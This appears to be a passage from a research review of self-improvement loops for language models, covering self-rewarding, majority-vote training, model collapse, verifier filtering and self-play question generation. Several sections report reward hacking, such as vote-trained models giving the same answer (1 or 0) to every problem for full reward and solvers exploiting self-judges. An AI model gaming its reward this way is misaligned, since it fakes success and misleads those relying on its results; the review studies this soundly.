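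The plateau depends on the assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier. If they improved at the same rate, the gap would never close, and the equations would predict steady improvement until uncertainty reached zero. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the gap narrowed during training, which supports the assumption for the models they tested.

They trained small Phi and Llama models for ten passes and fitted exponential curves to the results. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on grade-school problems. The curves explained more than 90% of the variation in its uncertainty, but many processes that level off look roughly exponential over ten points.

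A more serious weakness is that the equations infer ability from low uncertainty, even though a model can be certain and wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has zero uncertainty, so the equations treat its ability as perfect. They may describe how a loop levels off, but they can't be used to predict that it is about to collapse.

The equations also suggest that outside help can raise the limit by improving the verifier. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the chosen answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, Phi-4-mini scored 1.2 points higher than with self-training alone, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.4 points higher. On grade-school problems, where the smaller models were already nearly as accurate as DeepSeek-V3, the help made little difference or slightly reduced the score. Results varied by at most 2.2 points depending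 on whether the help came at the start, throughout or near the end.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each instruction and grade them, then trained it to prefer the responses with higher grades. They objected to frozen reward models because these can't improve during training and may never exceed the human judgements they learned from.

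Over three rounds, the model improved at following instructions and at grading. It outperformed several leading models of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model compares responses. Self-grading looked promising, but three rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would last.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a version of this loop for four rounds and compared it with one that also trained the model to grade better. In the second loop, the model judged its own judgements to produce training examples for grading.

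| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding had nearly levelled off by the fourth round, while the version that trained the grader was still improving. But the grader received new training examples only in the first two rounds, so the result doesn't show that a solver and a grader can keep improving together.

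Other attempts stopped improving sooner. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama-3-8B model that graded itself went from a win rate of 20.3% to 21.8%, then dropped to 16.9% in its third round. That loop reused the same instructions every round, and the researchers suspect that new ones would have reduced the drop. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), self-rewarding methods also do poorly on mathematics. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that a model's flawed reflection on its own work can reinforce its mistakes.

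There is also a theoretical case for self-rewarding. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version that grades each answer by its log-probability under the current model. This is a form of the sharpening Huang and colleagues describe, so it too depends on the model already favouring good answers.

### Training on majority votes

Voting can judge answers without a grader, as long as a program can compare them. *TTRL* (2025) uses votes to train a model on the test questions without the correct answers. It trains separately on each test, with 10 passes through a set of 500 mathematics problems and 80 through AIME 2024, a much smaller set of competition problems.

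Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested longer runs on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 answers per problem and compared vote rewards with rewards based on the true answers. At its best, the model trained on votes scored about twice as high as the original model. When trained on MATH or past AIME problems, it roughly matched the best score from training with the true answers.

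On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the vote-trained model at first kept pace with the model trained on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the other model kept improving. The vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the vote-trained model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a collapse, as did training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

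Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is optimal under the reward. If the model always answers 1, every vote is unanimous and every answer earns full reward. The model doesn't have to solve anything, so continued training can favour this policy once the model finds it.

Other collapsed models still reason sensibly. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers 0 to an unrelated physics problem and gets full reward for both. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that had collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on other kinds of task. The damage may therefore be confined to the final answer in some runs, whereas in Shafayat and colleagues' run it spread to the whole response.

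### How far training without labels can go

He and colleagues compared several such rewards and looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

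They also analyse the mathematics of voting. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to the vote reward multiplies its odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, and is unrelated to the β in the solver-verifier equations. With β = 1, one full update would raise a majority answer's probability from 60% to 80%, though real updates go only part of the way. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result and notes that it holds whether or not the answer is correct.

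These proofs explain a plateau better than a collapse. If the model settled on its original majority answer to each question, its accuracy would level off at that of the first votes. For accuracy to fall to nearly zero, the majority answers must change, which breaks the assumption behind He and colleagues' proof. A likely reason for the change is that training on many questions teaches the model a habit that it applies to all of them, such as always answering 1.

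Experiments with different numbers of problems support this explanation. He and colleagues ran 600 updates on sets ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. With 32 problems, the model trained on each one 600 times but changed much less overall than with 512. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, with a small set, the model soon answers each question the same way on every attempt, so the rewards no longer differ and learning stops. This may also be why the short test-time runs are safer.

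Another experiment used 32 problems on which nearly all the original majority votes were wrong. The votes stayed wrong throughout training, but the model still improved on two other sets of competition problems. He and colleagues take this as evidence that small-scale training is safe. But the improvement can't have come from correct votes, so it may resemble the gains Qwen models made from random rewards.

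Some models last much longer than others when trained on vote rewards. He et al. trained seven models and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. The counts ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that lasted longer generally gained more from training on true answers. A short, deliberately unstable run can therefore help identify which model to train, using less than a fifth as many tokens as full training, though the evidence comes from only seven models.

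### Keeping a fallible judge useful

The simplest remedy is to check the model against true answers periodically and stop training when its accuracy falls. This preserves the gains but doesn't add to them. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to choose a good stopping point. Accuracy on different tests peaked at about the same time, so one small set could be used in place of the others.

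A few labels can also correct the judge. Song and colleagues suggest using the labels to adjust how much weight the judge's scores get. The adjustment can even reverse the scores if higher ones turn out to go with worse answers.

Fixing the labels before training removes the incentive to give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once and used them as labels for the whole run. A model that always answers 1 is then rewarded only on questions whose label is 1. Training was much more stable than with updated votes, and the results were comparable. But fixed labels keep the original model's mistakes and can't improve as the model being trained does.

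*Co-rewarding*, an intermediate approach, uses a teacher that changes more slowly than the solver and also compares answers to related versions of a question, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The survey also describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

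Researchers can also be selective about which votes to trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of the DAPO dataset, chosen either by true accuracy or by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. The model did not collapse in three passes over the data and did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. The researchers caution that it might still collapse in a longer run. The vote reward also soon became so high that the model had little left to learn from it.

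Tools bring in information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round, and uses tools to check answers before the vote decides the reward. This makes the judge more like an exact checker, at least for steps a tool can check.

He and colleagues tested whether a model could check its own answers if the task were easy enough. They trained two Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and had each model judge whether its own expression reached the target. The accuracy of the rewards fell at around step 200, as the solver began to exploit the judge, then recovered and stayed above 50%. Performance on new puzzles kept improving and was much better than with a confidence reward.

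The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Since a few lines of code can check Countdown perfectly, the experiment is mainly useful as a test of self-judging. It shows that a fallible judge can sometimes recover from exploitation when checking is simple, but not that this would happen on problems the model finds as hard to check as to solve.

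## Training on self-generated text: model collapse and its remedies

Every loop in the last two sections had a judge, even if it was only a vote. Without one, a model trains on whatever it writes. This can lead to model collapse, in which the model loses rare content first and overall quality later. Researchers mostly studied it because they worried that future models might learn from web text written by earlier models. The same mathematics applies to any self-improvement loop with a weak or missing judge.

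### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

The simplest example is a model with only two numbers, the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Each generation (the usual word for a round in this literature) draws n samples from the current model, fits a new normal distribution to them and discards the samples. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. It is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. If the variance starts at σ², its expected value after t generations is

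(1 − 1/n)^t · σ².

With n = 100, this leaves about 37% of the original variance after 100 generations.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. If chance multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 each generation with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one generation of each leaves 0.75 of the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run with the corrected estimate has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, a typical run has about 13% left, well below the average of 37% across runs.

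The mean also drifts, because each new sample mean differs from the previous mean by a random amount. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with the corrected estimate, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. In any single run, the mean eventually settles, since its steps shrink along with the variance. The expected distance keeps growing because a few runs drift extremely far.

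Collapse takes longer with more samples per generation. Suresh and colleagues' bound implies that, with 100 samples, the standard deviation takes at most about 2,100 generations to have a 95% chance of being below a tenth of its original value. With a million samples, the bound is about 21 million generations.

### Why rare content goes first

Text can be roughly modeled as a list of words with different probabilities. Suppose a model draws n samples from this list and sets each word's new probability to its share of the samples. A word that appeared once now has a probability of 1/n, so the chance that it is missing from the next n samples is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n. If it is missing, its probability falls to zero and the model never produces it again. A word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to appear in the next samples.

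Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−λ/k).

Under a more exact version of their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with 82% for one that occurred ten times and nearly 100% for one that occurred 100 times. They also tested simple word-sequence models on a collection of Wikipedia text, generating a million tokens each time. The share of distinct sequences that survived was close to what they had predicted.

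The early losses in model collapse barely change a model's average score. If a thousand words each make up one millionth of a text, a model that loses all of them gets only 0.1% of the text wrong, even though those words may matter a great deal to some people.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Model collapse gained wide attention when Shumailov and colleagues published their results in *Nature*. They used OPT-125m, a Meta language model that was small even at the time, and wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced OPT's perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning the model was then about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens.

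They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five runs with different random seeds. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real articles got worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it got only slightly worse.

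Over successive generations, the models produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also more that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original.

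Generating the text with beam search may have sped up the loss of variety. Beam search looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities, so rare content has even less chance of reaching the next generation.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In both the normal distribution example and the main *Nature* experiment, new data replaces the old at every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding the new data to it. They used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, training a new model from scratch at each generation. The error on test stories rose for every model when generated stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed the same or fell when the stories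 accumulated.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control with entirely synthetic data that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Sampling more predictable text made the error rise faster, which supports the concern about beam search.

Results for other kinds of data were more mixed. Accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight generations for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. TinyStories is also an unusual choice of "real" data, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it.

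Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference using linear regression. Each generation fits d weights to T data points, then uses these weights to produce new labels with random noise of variance σ². If new labels replace the old ones, the nth model has an expected extra error of

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n.

If the labels accumulate, the n at the end becomes

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The reason is that the ith set of labels makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the weights only 1/i as far, and squaring this gives 1/i². If each generation instead discards the old data but produces a larger synthetic set, the terms are 1/i, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

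The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Model in the sequence | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000th | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

By the 100th model, only 1% of the accumulated data is original, but this is enough because the labels from early, accurate models also remain. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can even train entirely on another model's output without collapsing. Whether it collapses depends on whether any of its data can be traced back to a model without a stable source.

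A bounded error isn't enough for a self-improvement loop, though, because every later model in the last column is still worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly cites evidence that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Keeping the original data limits the damage from unfiltered output, but it doesn't make that output useful training data.

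### A dispute about words as well as results

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work finding that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. It also cites Fu and colleagues' theoretical result that a loop needs a non-negligible share of real data and a training procedure that is stable when repeated.

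Part of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on the model's error on real data, which must rise sharply, rise at all, or rise without limit, depending on the definition. Four are based on the model's output, which must lose all its variety, lose or blend whole categories, lose rare content, or include things the original data would never contain. The eighth defines collapse as extra training data helping less than real data would.

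The same result can therefore count as collapse or not. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem in the 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, where perplexity rose at first, then fell back to between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. The later models wrote text that the first would not have written, but their perplexity did not grow without limit.

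Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error for large models trained on the web, because developers keep old data, add new data and filter it better each year. They also argue that total collapse, where only one output is left, would take an enormous number of generations with web-sized data sets. But they do expect some rare content to disappear, and some rare words can vanish in the first generation. Two of these four researchers also worked on the accumulation paper, so the two papers are not independent.

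Their case rests on how companies build training sets from the web, where older text remains available when a new model is trained. It doesn't necessarily apply to self-improvement loops, which often train each round only on fresh output, although their designers can choose to keep the original data.

### What a verifier changes

A model may generate much better answers than it would normally pick, but its own probabilities may not identify them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a network on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. With a tolerance of 1%, its usual answer was correct 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time.

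They then worked out how good a verifier has to be. Suppose a generator labels examples as one of two types and is wrong with probability p. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. If there is unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept labels becomes perfect when p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything backwards when p is above it. At this threshold, the verifier keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, since p*ψ = (1 − p*)φ. A verifier that keeps 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones has a threshold of 0.8. The generator could be wrong 79% of the time and the classifier would still learn the right rule. Without filtering, φ and ψ are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

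The jump from perfect accuracy to zero accuracy depends on unlimited data and only two labels. The formula also uses overall rates, which can hide failures on particular kinds of question. If the verifier accepts most wrong answers to one kind of question, most of the answers kept for that kind may be wrong even when most of the whole data set is right.

Feng and colleagues also tested selection on news summaries written by Llama 2. A model trained on unselected summaries was worse than the one that wrote them, and more data did not fix this. Training on selected summaries could produce a better model than the original, even with an imperfect verifier. Although Llama 3 is the stronger model, it was worse at selecting Llama 2's summaries than Llama 2 itself. A verifier's usefulness depends on the ratio of the rates at which it keeps good and bad outputs from a given generator, and its general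 ability only roughly predicts that ratio.

These results concern a single round of selection. Over many rounds, the model moves towards the answers the verifier is most likely to accept. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, but the verifier is most likely to accept answers near 104. The model's answers are spread around its current best guess, and the accepted ones average halfway between that guess and 104. A model that starts at 80 moves to 92, 98, 101 and 102.5, and approaches 104. Its error falls from 20 to 1 in three rounds, then rises towards 4. A model that starts at 101 gets worse from the first round. In the terms used earlier, f(x) = 52 + 0.5x has a stable crossing at 104, regardless of the true answer.

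Early gains are therefore weak evidence about where a filtered loop will end up, so *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) treats near-term improvement and long-term convergence as separate questions. In the example, stopping after three rounds gives the best result, but only someone with outside information about the true answer would know to stop there.

The verifier also has to be precise enough for the model it checks. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this in linear regression without adding new real labels. It compares the verifier's threshold with √(d/n), the approximate size of the error left after initial training with d weights and n examples. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, that error is about 0.1. A verifier that rejects only errors above 0.5 would have almost nothing to reject, although it might have been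 useful earlier in training. The paper also cites evidence that a verified part of a synthetic data set can sometimes be more useful than a full human-written set.

### Three rounds with OLMo-2

Some studies of self-training report improvement and others report collapse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, noticed that the two groups usually ran different experiments. The studies that found improvement used capable models, carefully designed prompts or filters, and tests of useful skills. The studies that found collapse mostly used tiny models, let them generate text freely, and measured perplexity on the original training text.

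To separate these factors, they applied a simple method to capable models, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens, then continued its general training on them. It started from either an empty prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage sampled from its original training data. After each round, the researchers measured perplexity on the original data and scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

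The table gives the average test score after rounds 1, 2 and 3. The original models scored 59.9 (7B) and 65.3 (13B).

| Prompt | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 59.5, 58.9, 58.6 | 64.5, 64.2, 63.6 |
| 3 tokens | 59.2, 58.7, 58.4 | 64.6, 64.0, 63.1 |
| 64 tokens | 59.8, 59.5, 59.0 | 64.0, 63.9, 63.6 |

Every average was below the original, and each extra round lowered it further. The total drop was only 0.9 to 2.2 points, much milder than the decline of OPT-125m, which produced nonsense. Perplexity also ended higher in all six cases. It clearly improved along the way only for the 13B model with an empty prompt, falling from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round before rising to 10.24 by the third.

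Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering. They had the 7B model write three times as much text, divided the text into three groups by the model's own perplexity, and trained on one group at a time. After one round, training on the middle group gave an average score of 59.9, the same as the original model's, and training on either of the other two gave a slightly lower score. At best, therefore, filtering prevented the small loss on the tests. Perplexity measures only how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, so this filter adds no outside information about the text's quality.

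Falling text quality seems to explain the decline better than loss of variety does. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the generated text with the original training data. When the 7B model was given an empty prompt, GPT-4o preferred its text in 10.8% of comparisons after one round and 1.4% after three. The 7B model's text also became less varied in every round, but by the third round the 64-token prompts had produced the least varied text and the highest test score.

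Another possibility is that any further training would have hurt the models, for example because the learning rate was too high. The researchers checked this by training on a billion tokens of real text. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6 with text from the models' second training stage and to 66.3 with text from the first. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 with second-stage text and was slightly below the original, at 65.1, with first-stage text. Real text was therefore better than generated text for both sizes, but it clearly helped only the smaller model. The 7B model's gain from first-stage text is surprisingly large, given that the model had already trained on that type of text. About half of that gain came from a 19-point jump on one reading test.

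Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported improvements probably come from the knowledge people build into prompts and filters. Their experiments support the first claim for the two models they tested, over three rounds. The second is an inference, because they never ran a carefully designed method on the same models to measure how much each part contributed. It fits STaR and ReST-EM, whose filters relied on human-written answer keys and tests, but fits less well with the sharpening experiments of Huang and colleagues, where models improved by choosing among their own answers to set questions. The two sets of results are still compatible, because choosing the best of 50 answers to a question is much stronger selection than keeping a third of free-running text.

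### Why AlphaZero's own games did not make it collapse

AlphaZero also trained entirely on data it had generated, with no human games, and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero discarded each game after about 20 rounds. This is close to the arrangement that did worst in the experiments above, where new synthetic data kept replacing the old.

The important difference is that AlphaZero gets new information about the right answer from every finished game, because the rules determine who won and the network cannot alter them. When a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, all the information is in the first set, and each generation passes on a slightly less accurate version. If AlphaZero's network overrates a position, losses from that position correct the estimate, provided its opponent finds the right replies. A language model training on its own text would copy a similar error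 into its next training set.

The rules score the positions that come up in self-play but don't influence which ones do. Positions that self-play rarely reaches can drop out of the training data, much as rare words drop out of generated text. KataGo's games were also scored by exact rules, yet it misjudged rings of stones that almost never appeared in its own play.

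## Models that write their own problems

A loop that trains on a fixed set of problems gradually uses the set up. With GRPO, a problem teaches the solver something only if some of its answers pass and others fail. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers includes both kinds is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

This is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.95, and 8% at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. As training continues, the problems separate into those the solver nearly always gets right and those it nearly always gets wrong, and it can learn little more from either group. Liu and colleagues argue that STaR and similar methods level off once they have exhausted their initial problems.

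AlphaZero never ran short of problems because an equally strong copy of the player set them and the rules decided every game. In mathematics, a copy of a language model can write questions for the model to solve, but nothing guarantees that they have answers or get harder as the model improves. Rewarding the copy whenever the model fails, as in chess, would favour impossible or meaningless questions, while rewarding it whenever the model succeeds would favour trivial ones. Most loops therefore reward questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

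### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer trains first, while the solver's weights stay fixed. It writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward before penalties is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

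This has the same shape as the version in the first section, the smaller of s and 1 − s, but is twice as large. A question with p = 0.5 earns 1, one with p = 0.8 earns 0.4, and one that always gets the same answer earns 0.

The repetition penalty groups questions in the same batch that share much of their wording, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If 30 of 100 questions are near copies of one another, the reward for each drops by 0.3, to 0.7 for a question with p = 0.5 and to 0.1 for one with p = 0.8. The reward never falls below zero. GRPO uses these rewards to update the proposer.

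The updated proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. It then uses GRPO to train the solver to match the labels on the remaining questions. The next round starts from the two updated models.

Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests by 6.49 points. Removing the repetition penalty reduced the final score by 3.3 points, and removing the filter reduced it by 1.7.

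Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.64 to 52.10, compared with 53.72 for the full method, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require the difficulty reward. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share was about one-third.

### Hard questions and unclear ones

The proposer's reward measures disagreement between the solver's answers, but a badly worded question can also cause disagreement. For example, "What is half of 8 plus 6?" could mean 8/2 + 6, which is 10, or (8 + 6)/2, which is 7. If five of the solver's answers are 10 and five are 7, p is 0.5 and the question earns the full reward of 1, the same as a clear problem that the solver gets right half the time. It also passes the filter. Its label is then whichever answer wins the tie, so the solver learns to prefer one reading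 for no good reason.

Huang and colleagues treat the filter as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is unclear or its label unreliable. The filter removes questions that get ten different answers, but it can't detect a question with two plausible readings. Ambiguous questions are also probably easier to write than clear ones of the right difficulty. This would help explain why the share of valid questions fell so sharply in the ten-round run described in the first section.

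Even when every question is clear, the reward also trains the proposer to write questions whose majority-vote labels are less reliable. The reward is highest when 50% of the answers agree, but a majority answer with 50% agreement is more likely to be wrong than one with 90%. The less reliable labels add to the risk that training on votes will collapse.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid both unclear questions and wrong votes by having Python supply the answers. One model acts as proposer and solver, and every problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. Absolute Zero can turn this into three kinds of problem:

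- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output.
- In induction, it sees a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that also has to work on pairs it hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes or if the two results differ. Any problem that passes therefore has an answer, and Python can check the solver's attempt exactly.

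The proposer's reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem with r = 0.8 earns 0.2, and one with r = 0.1 earns 0.9. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver solves rarely but at least once, whereas R-Zero's reward is highest when the attempts split evenly.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder by 15.2 points on mathematics tests and 5.0 points on coding tests without training on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with overall gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, so some of the improvement may depend on behavior already present in Qwen models, as the improvement from random rewards did.

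Even with exact answers, the problems could become useless. According to Liu and colleagues, the proposer tended to drift towards trivial problems such as f(x) = x, a program that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues had started the loop with this same program as its only example.

The reward rules may contribute to the drift. A trivial problem earns zero because the solver always gets it right, but a program that fails the checks earns −1. Suppose the proposer's harder programs pass the checks 60% of the time and earn 0.5 when they do. Their average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is lower than the zero for trivial programs. Every valid problem also joins a pool of examples for later prompts, even if it earned zero, so trivial problems can lead the proposer to write more trivial problems.

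Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they ran this kind of self-play. The solver became less capable, and the proposer's problems began repeating the same patterns. An exact checker can verify answers, but it can't determine whether a problem is worth solving.

### Language Self-Play and SPICE

Language Self-Play (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is another attempt to train language models without outside data. R-Diverse (Li and colleagues) cites it among the evidence that self-play gains tend to level off or reverse after a few rounds.

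SPICE, also from 2025, draws its problems from a collection of documents, which give the proposer information that the solver lacks. For example, a proposer given a passage about a chemical reaction can ask about the result and take the answer from the passage, even if the model could not have worked it out alone. Liu and colleagues write that this reduces the risk of invented facts.

They are less sure how long a collection of documents can keep a loop going. They cite SPICE as evidence that a loop can keep finding new questions in the same text, but also argue that sampling from a fixed collection amounts to fine-tuning on it. Both views can be true if documents last longer than ready-made problems but still run out, since a page can support many questions of increasing difficulty but contains a limited number of facts.

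### Runs of five to fifteen rounds

Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero's performance eventually declined at every model size they tried. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds. Li and colleagues also found that the 4-billion-parameter model peaked in round 3. Its average score rose from 42.6 to 49.1, then fell to 42.9 by round 5.

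Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. They used GPT-4o to check whether R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to similar ones from earlier rounds. The share classified as repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

R-Diverse keeps a record of questions from all earlier rounds and penalises new ones that are solved in a similar way, even if the wording differs. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits might need the same equations as one about cars and wheels. To detect this, a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and R-Diverse compares the programs. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, to reduce forgetting.

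With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. The questions also seem to have become harder. The original model solved 47.5% of a sample from the first round and 39.0% of a sample from the fifth, though each sample had only 200 questions. The solver from round 4 solved 47.0% of the fifth-round sample, so the proposer was still writing questions that this solver got right about half the time.

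Five rounds is still a very short run, with 15 solver updates per round and 75 in total. R-Diverse could have slowed the decline without preventing it.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested this by running six methods for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. SPIN, the only one not yet described, trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own.

| Method | Best score | Round of best score | Score after round 15 |
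|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 42.99 | 4 | 28.93 |
| STaR | 45.43 | 9 | 36.37 |
| SPIN | 47.55 | 7 | 37.41 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27 | 9 | 41.58 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 | 9 | 44.32 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 | 8 | 45.47 |

Every method declined, including R-Diverse, which peaked in round 8 and then lost 4.4 points. R-Zero lasted much longer before declining than in the earlier tests, where it peaked in round 3. This may be because the amount of training in a round varies. Wang and colleagues train once through whatever data each round produces, whereas Li and colleagues use 15 updates per round. The scores are also hard to compare with the untrained model's, because Wang and colleagues label them as accuracy on MATH but elsewhere give the untrained model a score of 67.96 on a set of 500 MATH problems.

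Wang and colleagues study the plain loop most closely. They first call it R-Zero, but later describe it as a simpler loop that checks answers against the correct ones, and list R-Zero separately. They say its decline began in round 9, although its score had already dropped to 38.28 by round 8.

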